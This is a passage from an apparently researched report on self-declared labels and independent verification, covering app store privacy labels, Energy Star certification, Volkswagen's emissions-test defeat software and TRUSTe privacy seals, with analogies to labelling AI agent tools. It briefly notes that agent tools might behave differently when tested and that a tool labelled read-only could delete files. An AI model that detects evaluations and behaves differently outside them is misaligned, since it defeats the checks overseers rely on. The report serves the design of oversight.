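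Some of the 276 violations were probably minor. The planted item that apps sent most often was the operating system version, which the researchers did not regard as personal data, although Apple's list has a type for diagnostic information. Traffic tests can also overstate the problem slightly, because under Apple's definition an app "collects" data only if someone keeps it longer than it takes to answer the request, and researchers watching the phone can't see whether the server keeps it.

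Traffic from 282 apps included the field for the phone's advertising ID, filled with zeros because the user had not allowed tracking. Of these apps, 70 had labels that did not declare identifiers for tracking. Apple could easily find such mismatches itself, because the operating system detects when an app requests this ID and Apple could compare those requests with the labels.

### Labels against privacy policies

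Running apps is slow, so other researchers have compared labels with the privacy policies that developers must also publish. Ali and colleagues used a language model to read the policies of 474,669 apps and convert them into labels. For about 228,000 apps, the policy indicated that the developer collected data linked to users, but the label did not. Of the apps labelled "Data Not Collected", 97% had a policy indicating that the developer did collect data.

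Jain, Rodriguez and colleagues made a similar comparison in *ATLAS* and found at least one possible discrepancy in 88% of the apps that had both a label and a readable policy. They trained their software on labels written by developers, so it learned which labels usually accompany a given kind of policy. If most developers leave out the same data, the software may learn to leave it out too.

These rates are much higher than those from traffic tests, but they come from comparing labels with privacy policies rather than with the data apps send. A company's privacy policy often covers its website and all its apps, and lawyers have good reason to mention anything the company might do. Ali and colleagues estimate that 65% of the apps use policies based on templates. A small developer whose app collects nothing may have copied a template that mentions collecting names and email addresses, which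 would make an honest label look false. The 97% figure therefore can't be taken as the share of "Data Not Collected" labels that are untrue.

Ali and colleagues report that Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) examined the code of 1,759 apps and found that 80% of those labelled as collecting no data contained at least one tracking library. Having a tracking library doesn't prove that an app sent data, but it is a good reason to check the app's traffic.

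### Apple's unusual definitions

Filling in Apple's form correctly is hard even for developers who want to. Li and colleagues watched 12 developers create labels for their own apps on a copy of the form and then interviewed them. Many approved of the labels and were willing to disclose their practices, but mistakes were common. The labels would not be published, so the developers had little to gain from making their apps look good.

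Developers often made errors because Apple gives ordinary words specific meanings and they assumed the usual ones. For example, data that an app processes only on the phone doesn't count as "collected", so a developer who doesn't know this may declare too much. "Tracking" means combining data about a user with other companies' data for advertising, or sharing it with a data broker. This includes using a login library whose maker reuses the data to target ads in other companies' apps, even if the developer only wanted a login button. A developer who thinks tracking means following people's movements would probably not declare this.

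Apple's definitions of data types can also confuse developers. Xiao and colleagues found 140 apps that declared precise location as coarse location. Apple counts coordinates with three or more decimal places as precise, which a developer could easily overlook. The developers of another 376 apps may not have realized that an identifier shared by all of one company's apps on a phone counts as a device ID.

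### Library code that developers do not know

Third-party libraries seem to be the largest source of omissions. In the apps that Xiao and colleagues tested, 97% of the undeclared data from games and 81% from education apps went to third parties. The three most common destinations belonged to Google and Facebook.

Developers can seldom inspect what data a library sends, so they depend on its maker to tell them. Of the 30 most popular libraries in the Lalaine study, 18 had instructions from their makers on how to fill in Apple's privacy label form, and 11 of those sets of instructions were incorrect, incomplete or vague. The analytics library Flurry collected precise location by default in 76 of the apps with false labels, but its instructions did not suggest declaring location.

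In a follow-up study, *Measuring Compliance Implications of Third-party Libraries' Privacy Label Disclosure Guidelines*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for privacy label instructions from 305 leading libraries and found them for only 107. They built test apps around those libraries, ran the apps with 1,605 different settings using a tool called Colaine, and compared the traffic with the instructions. The instructions for 47 libraries were wrong.

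CleverTap, a library found in about 71,700 apps, shows how this produces false labels. Its instructions said a setting would stop it from collecting email addresses and gender, but the setting did not work. The researchers found nine apps whose developers had taken more care than most and used the setting, and eight of those apps had false labels as a result.

When the researchers contacted 39 library makers, 22 replied and 10 began correcting their instructions or documentation. Apple has also introduced *privacy manifests*, files in which a library's maker lists the data that the library collects. These should help developers who didn't know where to find this information. But manifests are also self-declared, and a maker that misunderstands its own library, as CleverTap apparently did, would probably write a false one.

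### Ignorance, incentives and over-declaring

Developers also have a reason to prefer short labels. Garg and colleagues, cited by Ali and colleagues, found that demand for an app falls when its label discloses sensitive data. Developers have the opposite incentive when writing a privacy policy, because leaving something out can lead to legal trouble and few users read the policy. This may explain part of the gap between labels and policies.

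Confused developers would sometimes declare too much, while developers trying to attract users would only declare too little. Over-declaring does occur. According to Jain and colleagues, the interviews by Li and colleagues showed that misconceptions led to errors in both directions. But omissions seem to be far more common. Ali and colleagues found about 228,500 apps that mentioned linked data only in the policy and about 23,000 that declared it only in the label. Broad policies explain some of this imbalance, but probably not all of it.

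The imbalance could arise without lying, because developers may not know that a library in their app is sending data, and so leave it out. The concentration of undeclared data in libraries fits this explanation, as does the CleverTap case. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because many free apps make money through advertising libraries, and a developer with something to hide would want to leave out the same data.

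A few patterns look more deliberate. Xiao and colleagues found 347 apps that said data was for app functionality but used it for advertising, which users mind more. They also found 169 apps that passed data through the phone's web browser, apparently using an exception in Apple's rules for users browsing the open web. The banking app Banco ABC Brasil Personal, for example, opened a web page with the user's precise location in the address, and the page sent it to nine other domains, including those of advertising companies. Any one of these cases could be careless design, but it is harder to believe that all of them are.

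In the most recent study, *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should*, Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues (2026) followed the labels of 926,240 apps from 2021 to 2024 and found that fewer than 6% ever changed. When developers changed a label, they mostly declared more, and 41.7% of the changes added data used for tracking. Yet the changes did not bring the labels much closer to the apps' privacy policies. Many of the labels that researchers found to be false in 2021 and 2022 are therefore probably still false, unless the apps themselves have changed.

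Alsahdi and colleagues also emailed 7,000 developers, received 128 usable replies and interviewed 19 of those who replied. Developers described the data practices of third-party libraries as a black box, and many valued the label as a way to market their app as privacy-friendly. The researchers attributed inaccurate labels mainly to uncertainty, divided responsibilities and poor tools. That may be too generous, because developers who knowingly publish false labels are unlikely to answer such an email. But they argue convincingly that developers who aren't sure whether something belongs on the label can easily settle on the more flattering answer.

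Ignorance probably causes most of the errors, while incentives make developers slow to find and correct them. Investigating a library takes time and results in a longer label and perhaps fewer downloads. *Helping Mobile Application Developers Create Accurate Privacy Labels*, by Gardner, Feng and colleagues, describes a tool that scans an app's code and helps the developer fill in the form. Such a tool would help developers who already want an accurate label, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to want one.

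Apple's form makes the problem worse because the easiest answer gives the most favorable label. An app developer in a hurry can answer "no" to the first question and get the "Data Not Collected" label, so carelessness alone can produce a false safe label. In MCP, by contrast, a tool supplier who leaves the fields empty gets the cautious default.

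## Google Play's Data Safety section

Google added privacy labels to its Android app store, Google Play, in 2022. Since 20 July 2022, almost every developer has had to fill in a form about the data an app handles, and Google shows the answers on the app's store page under "Data safety". As with Apple's labels, developers describe their own apps. But Google's rules let developers leave more data transfers undeclared than Apple's do, and Google does some checking of its own. Researchers tested the same apps several times during the scheme's first year, which provides some evidence on whether labels become more accurate over time.

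### Separate declarations of collecting and sharing

Google asks developers whether their app *collects* each type of data and whether it *shares* that data, whereas Apple asks about identity and tracking. Google defines collecting as sending data off the user's device and sharing as transferring it to a third party. Sharing includes transfers between servers after the data has left the phone.

Both definitions have exemptions. Developers don't have to declare data that the app processes only on the phone, or messages that only the sender and recipient can decrypt. If a server uses data briefly in memory and then discards it, as a weather service might do with a location, the developer reports this on the form but Google doesn't show it to users.

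The exemptions for sharing are broader. They cover transfers to "service providers" that process data on the developer's behalf, transfers for legal reasons, transfers of fully anonymized data, and transfers that the user initiates or agrees to after a prominent notice in the app. Suppose a fitness app stores its records with a hosting company, sends usage data to an analytics firm that works under its instructions, and gives email addresses to an advertiser after users tap "agree" on such a notice. Three other companies receive data, yet the developer can correctly declare that the app shares none. Apple's rules don't exempt transfers just because the user consented.

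Unlike Apple, Google reviews the form before publishing it, but it tells developers that this review "is not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of what they declare. If Google notices a discrepancy, it requires a correction and can block updates or remove the app.

### The same apps, tested over a year

*Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of whether these labels match what apps do. The researchers downloaded 4,986 free apps, up to 250 of the top apps in each of 20 categories. They ran the apps in September 2022 and then ran the versions available in March, June and September 2023, by which time about a fifth of the apps had left the sample.

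As in the tests of Apple's labels, software operated each app and searched its traffic for known values. It did this for five minutes per app and also recorded the app's calls to 94 functions that return personal or device data. If the app displayed a consent dialog, the software ran the app once accepting consent and once refusing it.

| Apps with undeclared data | March 2023 | June 2023 | September 2023 |
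|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 69.1% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| Sharing | 43.2% | 42.1% | 44.1% |
| Either | 80.9% | 80.7% | 81.5% |

The 2022 run found undeclared collection in 47% of apps, but it used a prototype of the software, so the rise to 69% probably doesn't mean the labels got worse.

These rates overstate how many developers broke Google's rules, because Arkalakis and colleagues counted data as collected once an app had read it, even if it never left the phone. Under Google's definition, an app that checks the phone's temperature or free memory without sending the result anywhere has nothing to declare.

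The sharing figures have a similar problem. The researchers based them on data found in network traffic, apparently without checking whether the recipient was a third party. They criticized Skype for declaring that it collected data without also declaring that it sent the data over the network, even though Google defines collection as sending data over the network. They also reported undeclared sharing by 24 of Google's own apps, some of which may only have been sending device identifiers to Google.

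The researchers openly disagree with Google's exemptions and think developers should declare all data that privacy law regulates. They measured labels against roughly that standard to get the 81% figure.

Some findings are harder to excuse, such as the twelve apps that sent personal data over unencrypted connections although their developers declared that it was encrypted. In September 2023, 504 apps declared none of the data that the researchers detected. The rate of undeclared sharing was 45% among apps that never asked for consent, so consent doesn't explain most of it. Third-party code accounted for 59% of the undeclared collection. The rest was attributed to the developers' own code, and developers can less easily claim not to know what that code does. However, the software counted any library it didn't recognize as the developer's own code.

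### Mozilla's grades and Google's objection

*See No Evil* (Stopper and Caltrider, 2023), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, compared the labels of 20 free and 20 paid apps with the apps' privacy policies. The researchers graded 16 apps "Poor" and 15 "Needs Improvement", and Mozilla announced that nearly 80% of the labels were false or misleading. Twitter and TikTok claimed on their labels that they did not share data with third parties, which Caltrider told The Record was "completely untrue".

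Google replied in a statement to Android Police that Mozilla had conflated company-wide privacy policies, which cover many products, with labels that each describe a single app. It also called the grades arbitrary. The first objection is fair, and it also applies to comparisons of Apple's labels with privacy policies.

Arkalakis and colleagues ran Mozilla's 20 free apps a month later and found no undeclared data in 10 that Mozilla had graded "Poor" or "Needs Improvement", even though their own standard was stricter than Google's. This doesn't prove that those 10 apps' labels are accurate, because a company can pass data from its servers to advertisers. A privacy policy may disclose such a transfer, but a test of the phone's traffic will miss it. A "no sharing" label can also be correct under Google's exemptions while the policy lists several recipients. In those cases, Google's rules make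 the label misleading even if the developer is honest.

### Declaring too much to pass review

*Unpacking Privacy Labels* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2023) studied the labels of a much larger group, the roughly 1.1 million apps with at least 1,000 downloads, and found signs of both under-reporting and over-reporting. Of the 15,000 most popular apps that declared no sharing, 42% contained at least one advertising or analytics library. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that some of those declarations were wrong, since some analytics companies may qualify as service providers.

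Other developers seemed to declare too much. About 3,500 apps listed at least six of the seven possible purposes for every type of data they collected, and 11.5% of apps declared precise location without permission to read it from the phone. Some of these location labels may be right, because Google's current rules also count a location inferred from an IP address.

Forty percent of apps declared that they neither collected nor shared data, but also that they encrypted it in transit. One developer explained that his app used Google's advertising library. He had checked that the library encrypted its data and declared the encryption, but had not declared the data itself. Google could find contradictions like this without running the apps.

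The researchers emailed developers whose labels looked odd, received 889 usable replies and analysed 225 of them. Developers complained of changing rules, too many options and unfamiliar words such as "ephemerally". Some said that Google repeatedly rejected the same form with little explanation and then accepted it, and others tried different answers until one passed. Of the developers who wrote that they collected no data, 41% had labels declaring that they did. Some of those labels were probably right, since many developers didn't count data collected by a library in their app as data they collected themselves.

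Several developers concluded that Google objected only when an app sent data it hadn't declared. One wrote that it was "safe to declare all possible data", and had declared phone numbers that the app didn't collect. Google's warnings fit this conclusion. In one, Google reported detecting undeclared data leaving the device and threatened to reject updates after 22 August 2022.

Penalizing only omissions makes sense if the aim is to protect users from labels that falsely suggest an app is safe. But it gives a developer who can't work out the right answer a reason to tick every box, and users can learn little from the resulting label. Reviewers of agent tools could create the same incentive by rejecting only tools whose labels understate their risk, though the extra approval prompts would give suppliers a reason not to mark everything destructive.

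### Frequent changes without better labels

Coverage improved during the first year. Khandelwal and colleagues counted 312,000 apps with labels in June 2022 and 539,000 in May 2023, ten months after the deadline. The later count was only 46.8% of the apps in their sample. Every app with more than 10 billion downloads had a label, compared with 39% of apps in the least downloaded group. About a year later, *KeyDroid* (2025), a study of how Android apps store encryption keys, found that coverage had risen significantly but fell well short of what Google required.

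Developers also changed the labels of about 40% of apps at least once in the first year, a far larger share than in Apple's store. The changes went in both directions. Some 45,000 apps that had declared no data collection began to declare it, and 44,000 that had declared it stopped. For sharing, 37,000 apps added a declaration and 42,000 withdrew one. Some changes were corrections, and others followed real changes in the app, as when a developer removed advertisements and the library that came with them.

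In repeated tests, Arkalakis and colleagues found that this did little to improve accuracy. Between March and June 2023, 81 apps eliminated all their discrepancies, 72 apps that previously had none developed some, and 3,282 still had them. By September, 179 apps were collecting data that they had declared in March but no longer declared, and 270 were sharing data that they had previously declared sharing but no longer declared.

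Google did some enforcement: it warned some developers and may have removed some apps. Of the 225 apps that had disappeared from the store by September 2023, 213 (95%) had discrepancies in March, compared with 81% of the whole sample. But the researchers didn't report why the apps disappeared, and a neglected app is likely both to have a bad label and to be withdrawn. Whatever enforcement there was didn't produce a measurable improvement over those six months.

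Nobody seems to have repeated this test since, so the later evidence is indirect. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) used a language model to compare labels and privacy policies collected for 6,051 apps in August and September 2025. The comparison covered 14 categories of data, and more than 90% of apps had at least one mismatch. In 26% of the comparisons about data sharing, the label omitted a category found in the policy, and the reverse happened in 5%.

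Google's objection to Mozilla applies here too. Khatun and Bello also treated a vague clause such as "we may share your information" as an admission that the app shared everything it collected. They report that when they handled such clauses differently, labels still omitted more about sharing than about collection. With 14 categories to compare, a few reading errors by the model would also give many accurate apps a mismatch. Comparing the 90% with Mozilla's 80% therefore can't show that labels got worse, but it gives no sign that they got better.

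Developers were also still struggling. Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig (2026), in *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure*, surveyed 41 Android developers in late 2024 and read 172 online discussions. More than a third of those surveyed did not sort their data into Google's categories, several because they believed their apps collected none. Most were confident that they knew what their apps collected, but much less confident about translating it into Google's terms.

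### What the security badge covers

Developers can add a badge to the Data safety section stating that the app has passed an independent security review. The developer chooses a Google-authorized laboratory and pays it to test the public version of the app. According to the App Defense Alliance, the industry group behind the scheme, the laboratory tests the app against Level 1 requirements from OWASP, an organization that publishes security standards. The laboratory tells the developer what to fix and reports to Google once the app passes, usually within two or three weeks. The alliance's newer mobile standard covers matters such as data storage, authentication and networking (Duff, 2024, *App Defense Alliance Releases New Data Security Standards*).

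The review doesn't establish whether the app's privacy label is true. Google warns developers in its rules that the review "may not be scoped to verify" the declarations, and tells users outright on its help page that the review does not verify them. OWASP's testing guide includes a test of store labels in its section *Testing User Privacy Protection*, but the tester only checks that the developer has provided the information and considers whether it seems reasonable. OWASP tells testers not to give assurance about privacy violations. An app can therefore earn the badge with a false label, and users will see the badge in the same section as the false declarations.

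No study seems to have properly tested whether apps with the badge have more accurate labels. The only figures come from the few badged apps in Arkalakis and colleagues' sample. Discrepancies appeared in 16 of 34 (47%) in March 2023, 8 of 26 (31%) in June and 9 of 27 (33%) in September. These rates are far below the 81% for all apps, and the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The review may not have caused the difference. Developers who pay for a security test probably have more staff and take more care over forms. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare badge holders with similar apps without the badge, or test apps before and after review. Even without knowing the cause, a user could treat the badge as a sign of a careful developer, but a third of the apps that carried it in September 2023 had undeclared data by the study's strict standard.

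Google has since introduced a "Verified" badge for VPN apps, which route a user's internet traffic through another company's servers. To qualify, an app must pass a Level 2 security assessment, have at least 10,000 installs and 250 reviews, and have been in the store for 90 days. Google says the badge highlights developers who are transparent in the Data safety section. The published criteria require developers to submit a declaration for that section, but they don't require anyone to compare it with what the app does. Google describes these criteria as incomplete.

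## Energy Star and diesel emissions: product labels and independent testing

Until the end of 2010, Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, relied mostly on manufacturers' own claims. Since 2011, independent bodies have had to certify products before they can carry the label, and they retest a sample every year. We can therefore compare the same label with and without checks, which we can't do for the app stores. In the product groups tested under both systems, the share of models falling short of the standard seems to have dropped from 8–10% to about 3%, though the samples are small. Laboratory tests can still miss violations, as they did with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met US emissions rules in the laboratory but emitted many times the legal limit on the road.

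### Labels on the manufacturer's word

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Energy Star in 1992 for computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy (DOE) joined in 1996. By 2009 the label covered more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers. It generally meant that a product was 10% to 25% more efficient than federal law required. To get the label, a manufacturer signed a partnership agreement, sent in each model's energy figures and certified that the model met the standard. Most product categories required no outside test.

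Manufacturers had several reasons to want the label. Federal agencies generally had to buy labelled products or other products the government had designated as efficient. Buyers could claim tax credits on some products, and the government had set aside nearly $300 million for state rebates on labelled appliances. If a refrigerator used more electricity than its maker claimed, the owner paid slightly higher bills and would probably never find out why.

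In June 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, began testing whether a dishonest company could get the Energy Star label. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), its investigators invented four manufacturers, using only websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the label before they had any approved products. Nobody from the program called them or visited their addresses.

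The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products. The program approved 15, refused two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, and a room air cleaner that the fictitious company's website pictured as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

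### Why nothing caught the fake products

The program did not routinely compare a manufacturer's figures with the product. An automated system handled the alarm clock's form and alerted staff only to unusual energy figures. EPA officials told GAO that the clock's figures were plausible, so probably nobody had read the description.

The program also approved a dehumidifier that the investigators claimed was 20% more efficient than the best one on its list. Staff emailed to ask whether the figure was right, and approved the product after the investigators replied that it was.

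Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. The investigators claimed that the Home Ventilating Institute had tested their ventilating fan. Officials checked with the institute, found that it had not, and refused the label. They also refused a light bulb that lacked results from an accredited laboratory. For the air cleaner, the investigators left the safety file number blank and told officials by email that the product met the safety standard. Officials accepted this without asking the laboratory. The investigators never got an answer about the fourth product, a string of decorative lights. A rule requiring outside tests was therefore useful only when officials checked that the tests had taken place.

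Officials argued that other safeguards, such as market tests and reports from competitors, applied once a product was on sale. They also thought the warning on application forms that false statements were a crime would deter cheating, although the warning cited the wrong part of the US Code. GAO did not test the post-sale safeguards, but its *Energy Star* (2011) reports that EPA tested no Energy Star products from 1992 through 2001 and only 244 models from 2002 through 2009. Complaints from competitors did lead to a dispute between DOE and LG over how to test certain refrigerators, and DOE ordered LG to remove the label from some of them.

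The undercover test measured how easily a determined cheat could get the label, so its 15 approvals out of 20 do not mean that three-quarters of the labels on real products were false.

### Certification and yearly retesting

In September 2009, before GAO published its results, EPA and DOE agreed to require laboratory testing. The new rules took effect on 1 January 2011 and added checks before and after a product goes on sale.

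Before a model can carry the Energy Star label, an EPA-recognized laboratory must test it. A *certification body*, an independent organization that EPA also recognizes, must then review the results and certify that the model meets the standard. Separate accreditation bodies assess whether the laboratories and certification bodies are competent. Manufacturers can still use their own laboratories if a certification body witnesses or supervises the tests, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*. EPA now oversees more than 20 certification bodies and more than 500 laboratories, according to its *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products*.

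Each year, certification bodies must also retest 5% to 20% of the models already on sale, depending on the category, according to EPA. EPA can nominate up to half of the sample, for example because a model sells well or its maker has failed tests before, and the certification body picks the rest at random. It gets the products from shops or warehouses where possible and may not let the manufacturer choose which unit to test, since the manufacturer could pick an unusually good one.

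If a model fails, the certification body reports it to EPA. Under the 2011 procedure, the body had two days to report the failure, and the manufacturer then had 20 days to respond. If EPA disqualifies the model, the manufacturer must stop using the label on it, and EPA adds it to a public list. EPA also searches online every year for disqualified models that still carry the logo. According to EPA's *Disqualification Procedures* (2018), it can disqualify some products without a test, for instance when a company markets a product for a use outside its category.

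### Failure rates before and after

The best figures from the earlier system come from a pilot program in which DOE tested one unit each of 239 labelled appliance models in 2010 (DOE, 2012). It investigated further if the unit missed the standard by more than 5%, which happened with 44 models, or 18%. After testing more units, DOE cleared 12 of the 44. It referred 24 to EPA, although the detailed results for each product type add up to only 19 or 20. It did not retest the others, mostly because they were no longer on sale.

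EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that 74 of the 1,218 models tested in 2023 were disqualified, a compliance rate of 94%. The overall rates for the two years are not comparable because the 2023 tests covered many products the pilot did not, such as light fittings, computers and windows. The table below includes only the product groups tested in both years.

| Product group | Tested in 2010 | Referred to EPA | Tested in 2023 | Disqualified in 2023 |
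|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators and freezers | 94 | 8 | 120 | 5 |
| Room air conditioners | 77 | 9–13 | 20 | 0 |
| Clothes washers | 39 | 1–2 | 19 | 1 |
| Dishwashers | 10 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Water heaters | 19 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 239 | 19–24 (8–10%) | 189 | 6 (3%) |

This suggests that the failure rate fell by more than half, but the two years are hard to compare. Room air conditioners account for about half of the 2010 referrals, and the 2023 sample contains far fewer of them. Without them, the rate fell from 6–7% to just under 4%, which could be due to chance. A referral is also not quite the same as a disqualification, and some models that EPA disqualified in 2023 had failed tests in an earlier year.

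Other official figures vary so much that a selected pair could show almost any trend. In 2007, EPA reported only three failures among the 172 models it had tested so far, or under 2%, but it had concentrated on high-volume products such as televisions and computers. Under the new system, the compliance rate in 2012 was 93%, according to an industry association quoted in Contracting Business' *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013). EPA (2015) reports that certification bodies tested 2,070 products in 2014 and that the agency disqualified 58, or about 3%.

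Much of this variation probably comes from which products were chosen for testing. Lighting made up 11% of the models tested in 2023 but 45 of the 74 disqualifications. All other products had 29 disqualifications against 1,086 models tested, or fewer than 3%. EPA had already responded to high failure rates among compact fluorescent bulbs by retesting other bulbs from the same factories, since one factory often supplies several brands. The failure rate for those bulbs then fell "meaningfully", according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Products Integrity Archive Page*.

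Even before 2011, Energy Star labels seem to have been more accurate than app privacy labels are now. Appliance makers had to meet federal minimum standards anyway, they could measure their own products with an agreed method, and their competitors had laboratories and a motive to expose false claims. App developers often don't know what data the libraries in their apps collect, and their competitors seem to have little interest in finding out.

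### Who bears the costs

Manufacturers pay for both the certification and the yearly retests, which gives the testers a reason to keep them happy. Because manufacturers pay, the government got far more testing when the new rules took effect, while the combined federal budget for Energy Star hardly changed ($60.6 million in 2010 and $60.3 million in 2011).

For its 2011 report, GAO interviewed 23 randomly chosen manufacturers in the program. Almost all said taking part had become more expensive, and many considered outside testing an unnecessary cost. Small companies and makers of specialty products were the most worried, because they had to spread the cost of a test over fewer sales. Some planned to submit fewer models, so some efficient products may have lost the label because their makers wouldn't pay for the test. Still, almost all the manufacturers intended to stay in the program, and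 18 of the 23 were satisfied with their decision to join. Retailers, states and utilities, which didn't pay for the tests, thought testing made the label more credible.

Manufacturers also objected that they had no independent body to appeal to. The program was officially voluntary, but some retailers would rarely stock an appliance without the label, and many government buyers and rebate programs required it. A company could dispute a failed test with EPA, but EPA's decision was final. GAO recommended that EPA consider whether it needed an independent review process, and EPA neither agreed nor disagreed.

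DOE's own pilot gives this complaint some support. About a third of the models that failed on a single unit and went on to further tests turned out to meet the standard, so acting on the first result would have punished their manufacturers unfairly. For products that qualified on the basis of several units, the 2011 rules therefore called for testing three more units before a model could fail. Products that qualified on a single unit, such as computers, could fail on a single test.

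### Energy Star in 2026

The Energy Star label still exists and still requires outside testing. In early 2025, news emerged that EPA planned to eliminate the program. Congress instead set aside at least $33 million for EPA to run it in fiscal year 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). On 3 March 2026, DOE and EPA (2026) agreed to transfer the program's leadership to DOE. The move is due to be completed in July 2027, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026).

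Some of Energy Star's agreements are with EPA alone and will need changing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026). EPA has also not worked on updating the efficiency standards since early 2025. Old standards can make a label less useful even if every claim is true. In 2010, for example, EPA estimated that 87% of standard-sized dishwashers would meet a standard DOE had written two years earlier, so buyers would have learned very little from the label.

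EPA also ended the label for most lighting after 2024, because ordinary lighting had become very efficient. This removed the products that failed most often, so the overall compliance rate will probably rise even if no manufacturer becomes more careful.

### Volkswagen's software and the official test

Energy Star's retests work only if a product behaves in the laboratory as it does in a customer's home. GAO's 2010 report mentioned findings by Consumer Reports and DOE's inspector general that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. The best-known case of such cheating involved cars.

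A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA to sell a model in the United States. In the emissions test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds and instruments measure the exhaust. Regulators publish the schedule so that every company faces the same test and other laboratories can repeat it. As a result, carmakers also know exactly what the test looks like.

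Volkswagen used this knowledge to write software that could detect the test. According to EPA's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test, the car follows the official speeds on rollers, but nobody needs to steer it. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it switched to other settings, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and breathing problems, rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level. The notice covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States, and Volkswagen soon acknowledged that some 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

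Buying cars at random from dealers would not have exposed this if the laboratory had run the same test, because every car contained the software and would have passed.

Researchers found the discrepancy by testing cars outside the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars' emissions on American roads. Gregory Thompson and colleagues put portable equipment in the cars and drove them through cities, on highways and up hills. In their 2014 report, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit. Both Volkswagens met the limit when the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, tested them on rollers.

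The BMW's results made it hard to blame the roads or the portable equipment, but the measurements could not show why the Volkswagens emitted more. Volkswagen attributed the excess to technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall that it said would fix them. California's regulator tested repaired cars in 2015 and found they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted to the software more than a year after the university's report, and only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

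A car can have a legitimate reason to detect a test. On rollers, for example, it may need to turn off its stability control, which would misread front wheels spinning while the rear wheels stand still. The violation was using the detection to reduce emissions controls on the road. To establish that, an investigator has to compare the car's behaviour in the test and on the road, or work out what the software does.

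Regulators responded by making tests harder to predict. A week after the notice, EPA told carmakers that it might test cars under other conditions drivers could reasonably expect. The European Union began requiring road tests for new car models in 2017.

### What each kind of check catches

Energy Star and the Volkswagen case involve four kinds of check, each of which can find false claims that the others miss.

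| Check | What it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting paperwork | Missing documents, contradictions, implausible products, and invented test results if someone contacts the laboratory | A plausible false figure |
| Testing in a laboratory before sale | A false figure for the unit tested | A specially prepared unit, or a later change to the product |
| Testing random samples from the market | Specially prepared units, later changes and poor quality control | A product that detects the test, or a false label on a model outside the sample |
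| Monitoring in ordinary use | Behaviour that differs from the official test, whatever the cause | Behaviour that is rare or that nobody records |

Inspecting paperwork is the cheapest of these checks, and any careful reader would have rejected GAO's alarm clock. But that reader would have had no reason to question the fictitious refrigerator, because its description and figures were ordinary. Detecting a plausible false claim requires testing the product or, if the product doesn't exist, asking to see one.

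Random sampling works partly by deterrence, since most models go untested in any given year. If a certification body picked 10% of models at random each year, a falsely labelled model that stayed on sale for three years would have about a 27% chance of being tested. That risk deters a manufacturer only if failing is expensive. The retests of other bulbs from the same factory made failing more expensive, because one bad bulb could lead to the discovery of others.

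Monitoring in use is the only one of the four that a product cannot pass just by performing well during the official test, so it is also relevant to agent tools that might behave differently when tested. But its results are harder to interpret. A refrigerator uses more power in a hot kitchen, and a car emits more on a steep hill, so a small excess may have an innocent explanation. Volkswagen's excess was too large for ordinary driving conditions to explain, but a company that cheated by 20% might have been able to attribute the excess to the weather.

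Monitoring also starts only after people have begun using the product. Volkswagen sold the cars in the United States for about seven years before it confessed. If an agent tool labelled read-only deletes files, later users could learn this from a record of its behaviour, but the first user would already have lost the files.

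## Who pays the checker: web privacy seals and pollution audits in Gujarat

Energy Star's testers depend on fees from the manufacturers they check. Two other cases show the harm this kind of arrangement can do. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, and in one large comparison, sites with its seal were twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired and paid by factories reported many illegal pollution levels as legal. When researchers changed how the auditors got their work and pay, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

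### What a TRUSTe seal covered

TRUSTe started in 1997 as a non-profit and became a company in 2008. A website that met its requirements could pay up to $7,999 a year to display its seal. The site had to disclose what personal information it collected and how it used it, and to accept complaints through TRUSTe's Watchdog process. But TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves, according to Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, so the seal was largely a self-declaration.

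In 1999, the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private certification as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy, citing the seal programs TRUSTe and its rival BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau. Companies seem to have found the seals worth buying. eBay displayed TRUSTe's seal on its registration page, and hundreds of firms renewed theirs every year.

### Certified sites against uncertified ones

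Edelman, of Harvard Business School, examined whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor and disclosed that he sat on the company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software typed a new email address into every form it found on a website and counted the messages each form produced. It also installed the programs that sites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Other tests checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed these tests.

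He applied this measure to about half a million of the most popular websites.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
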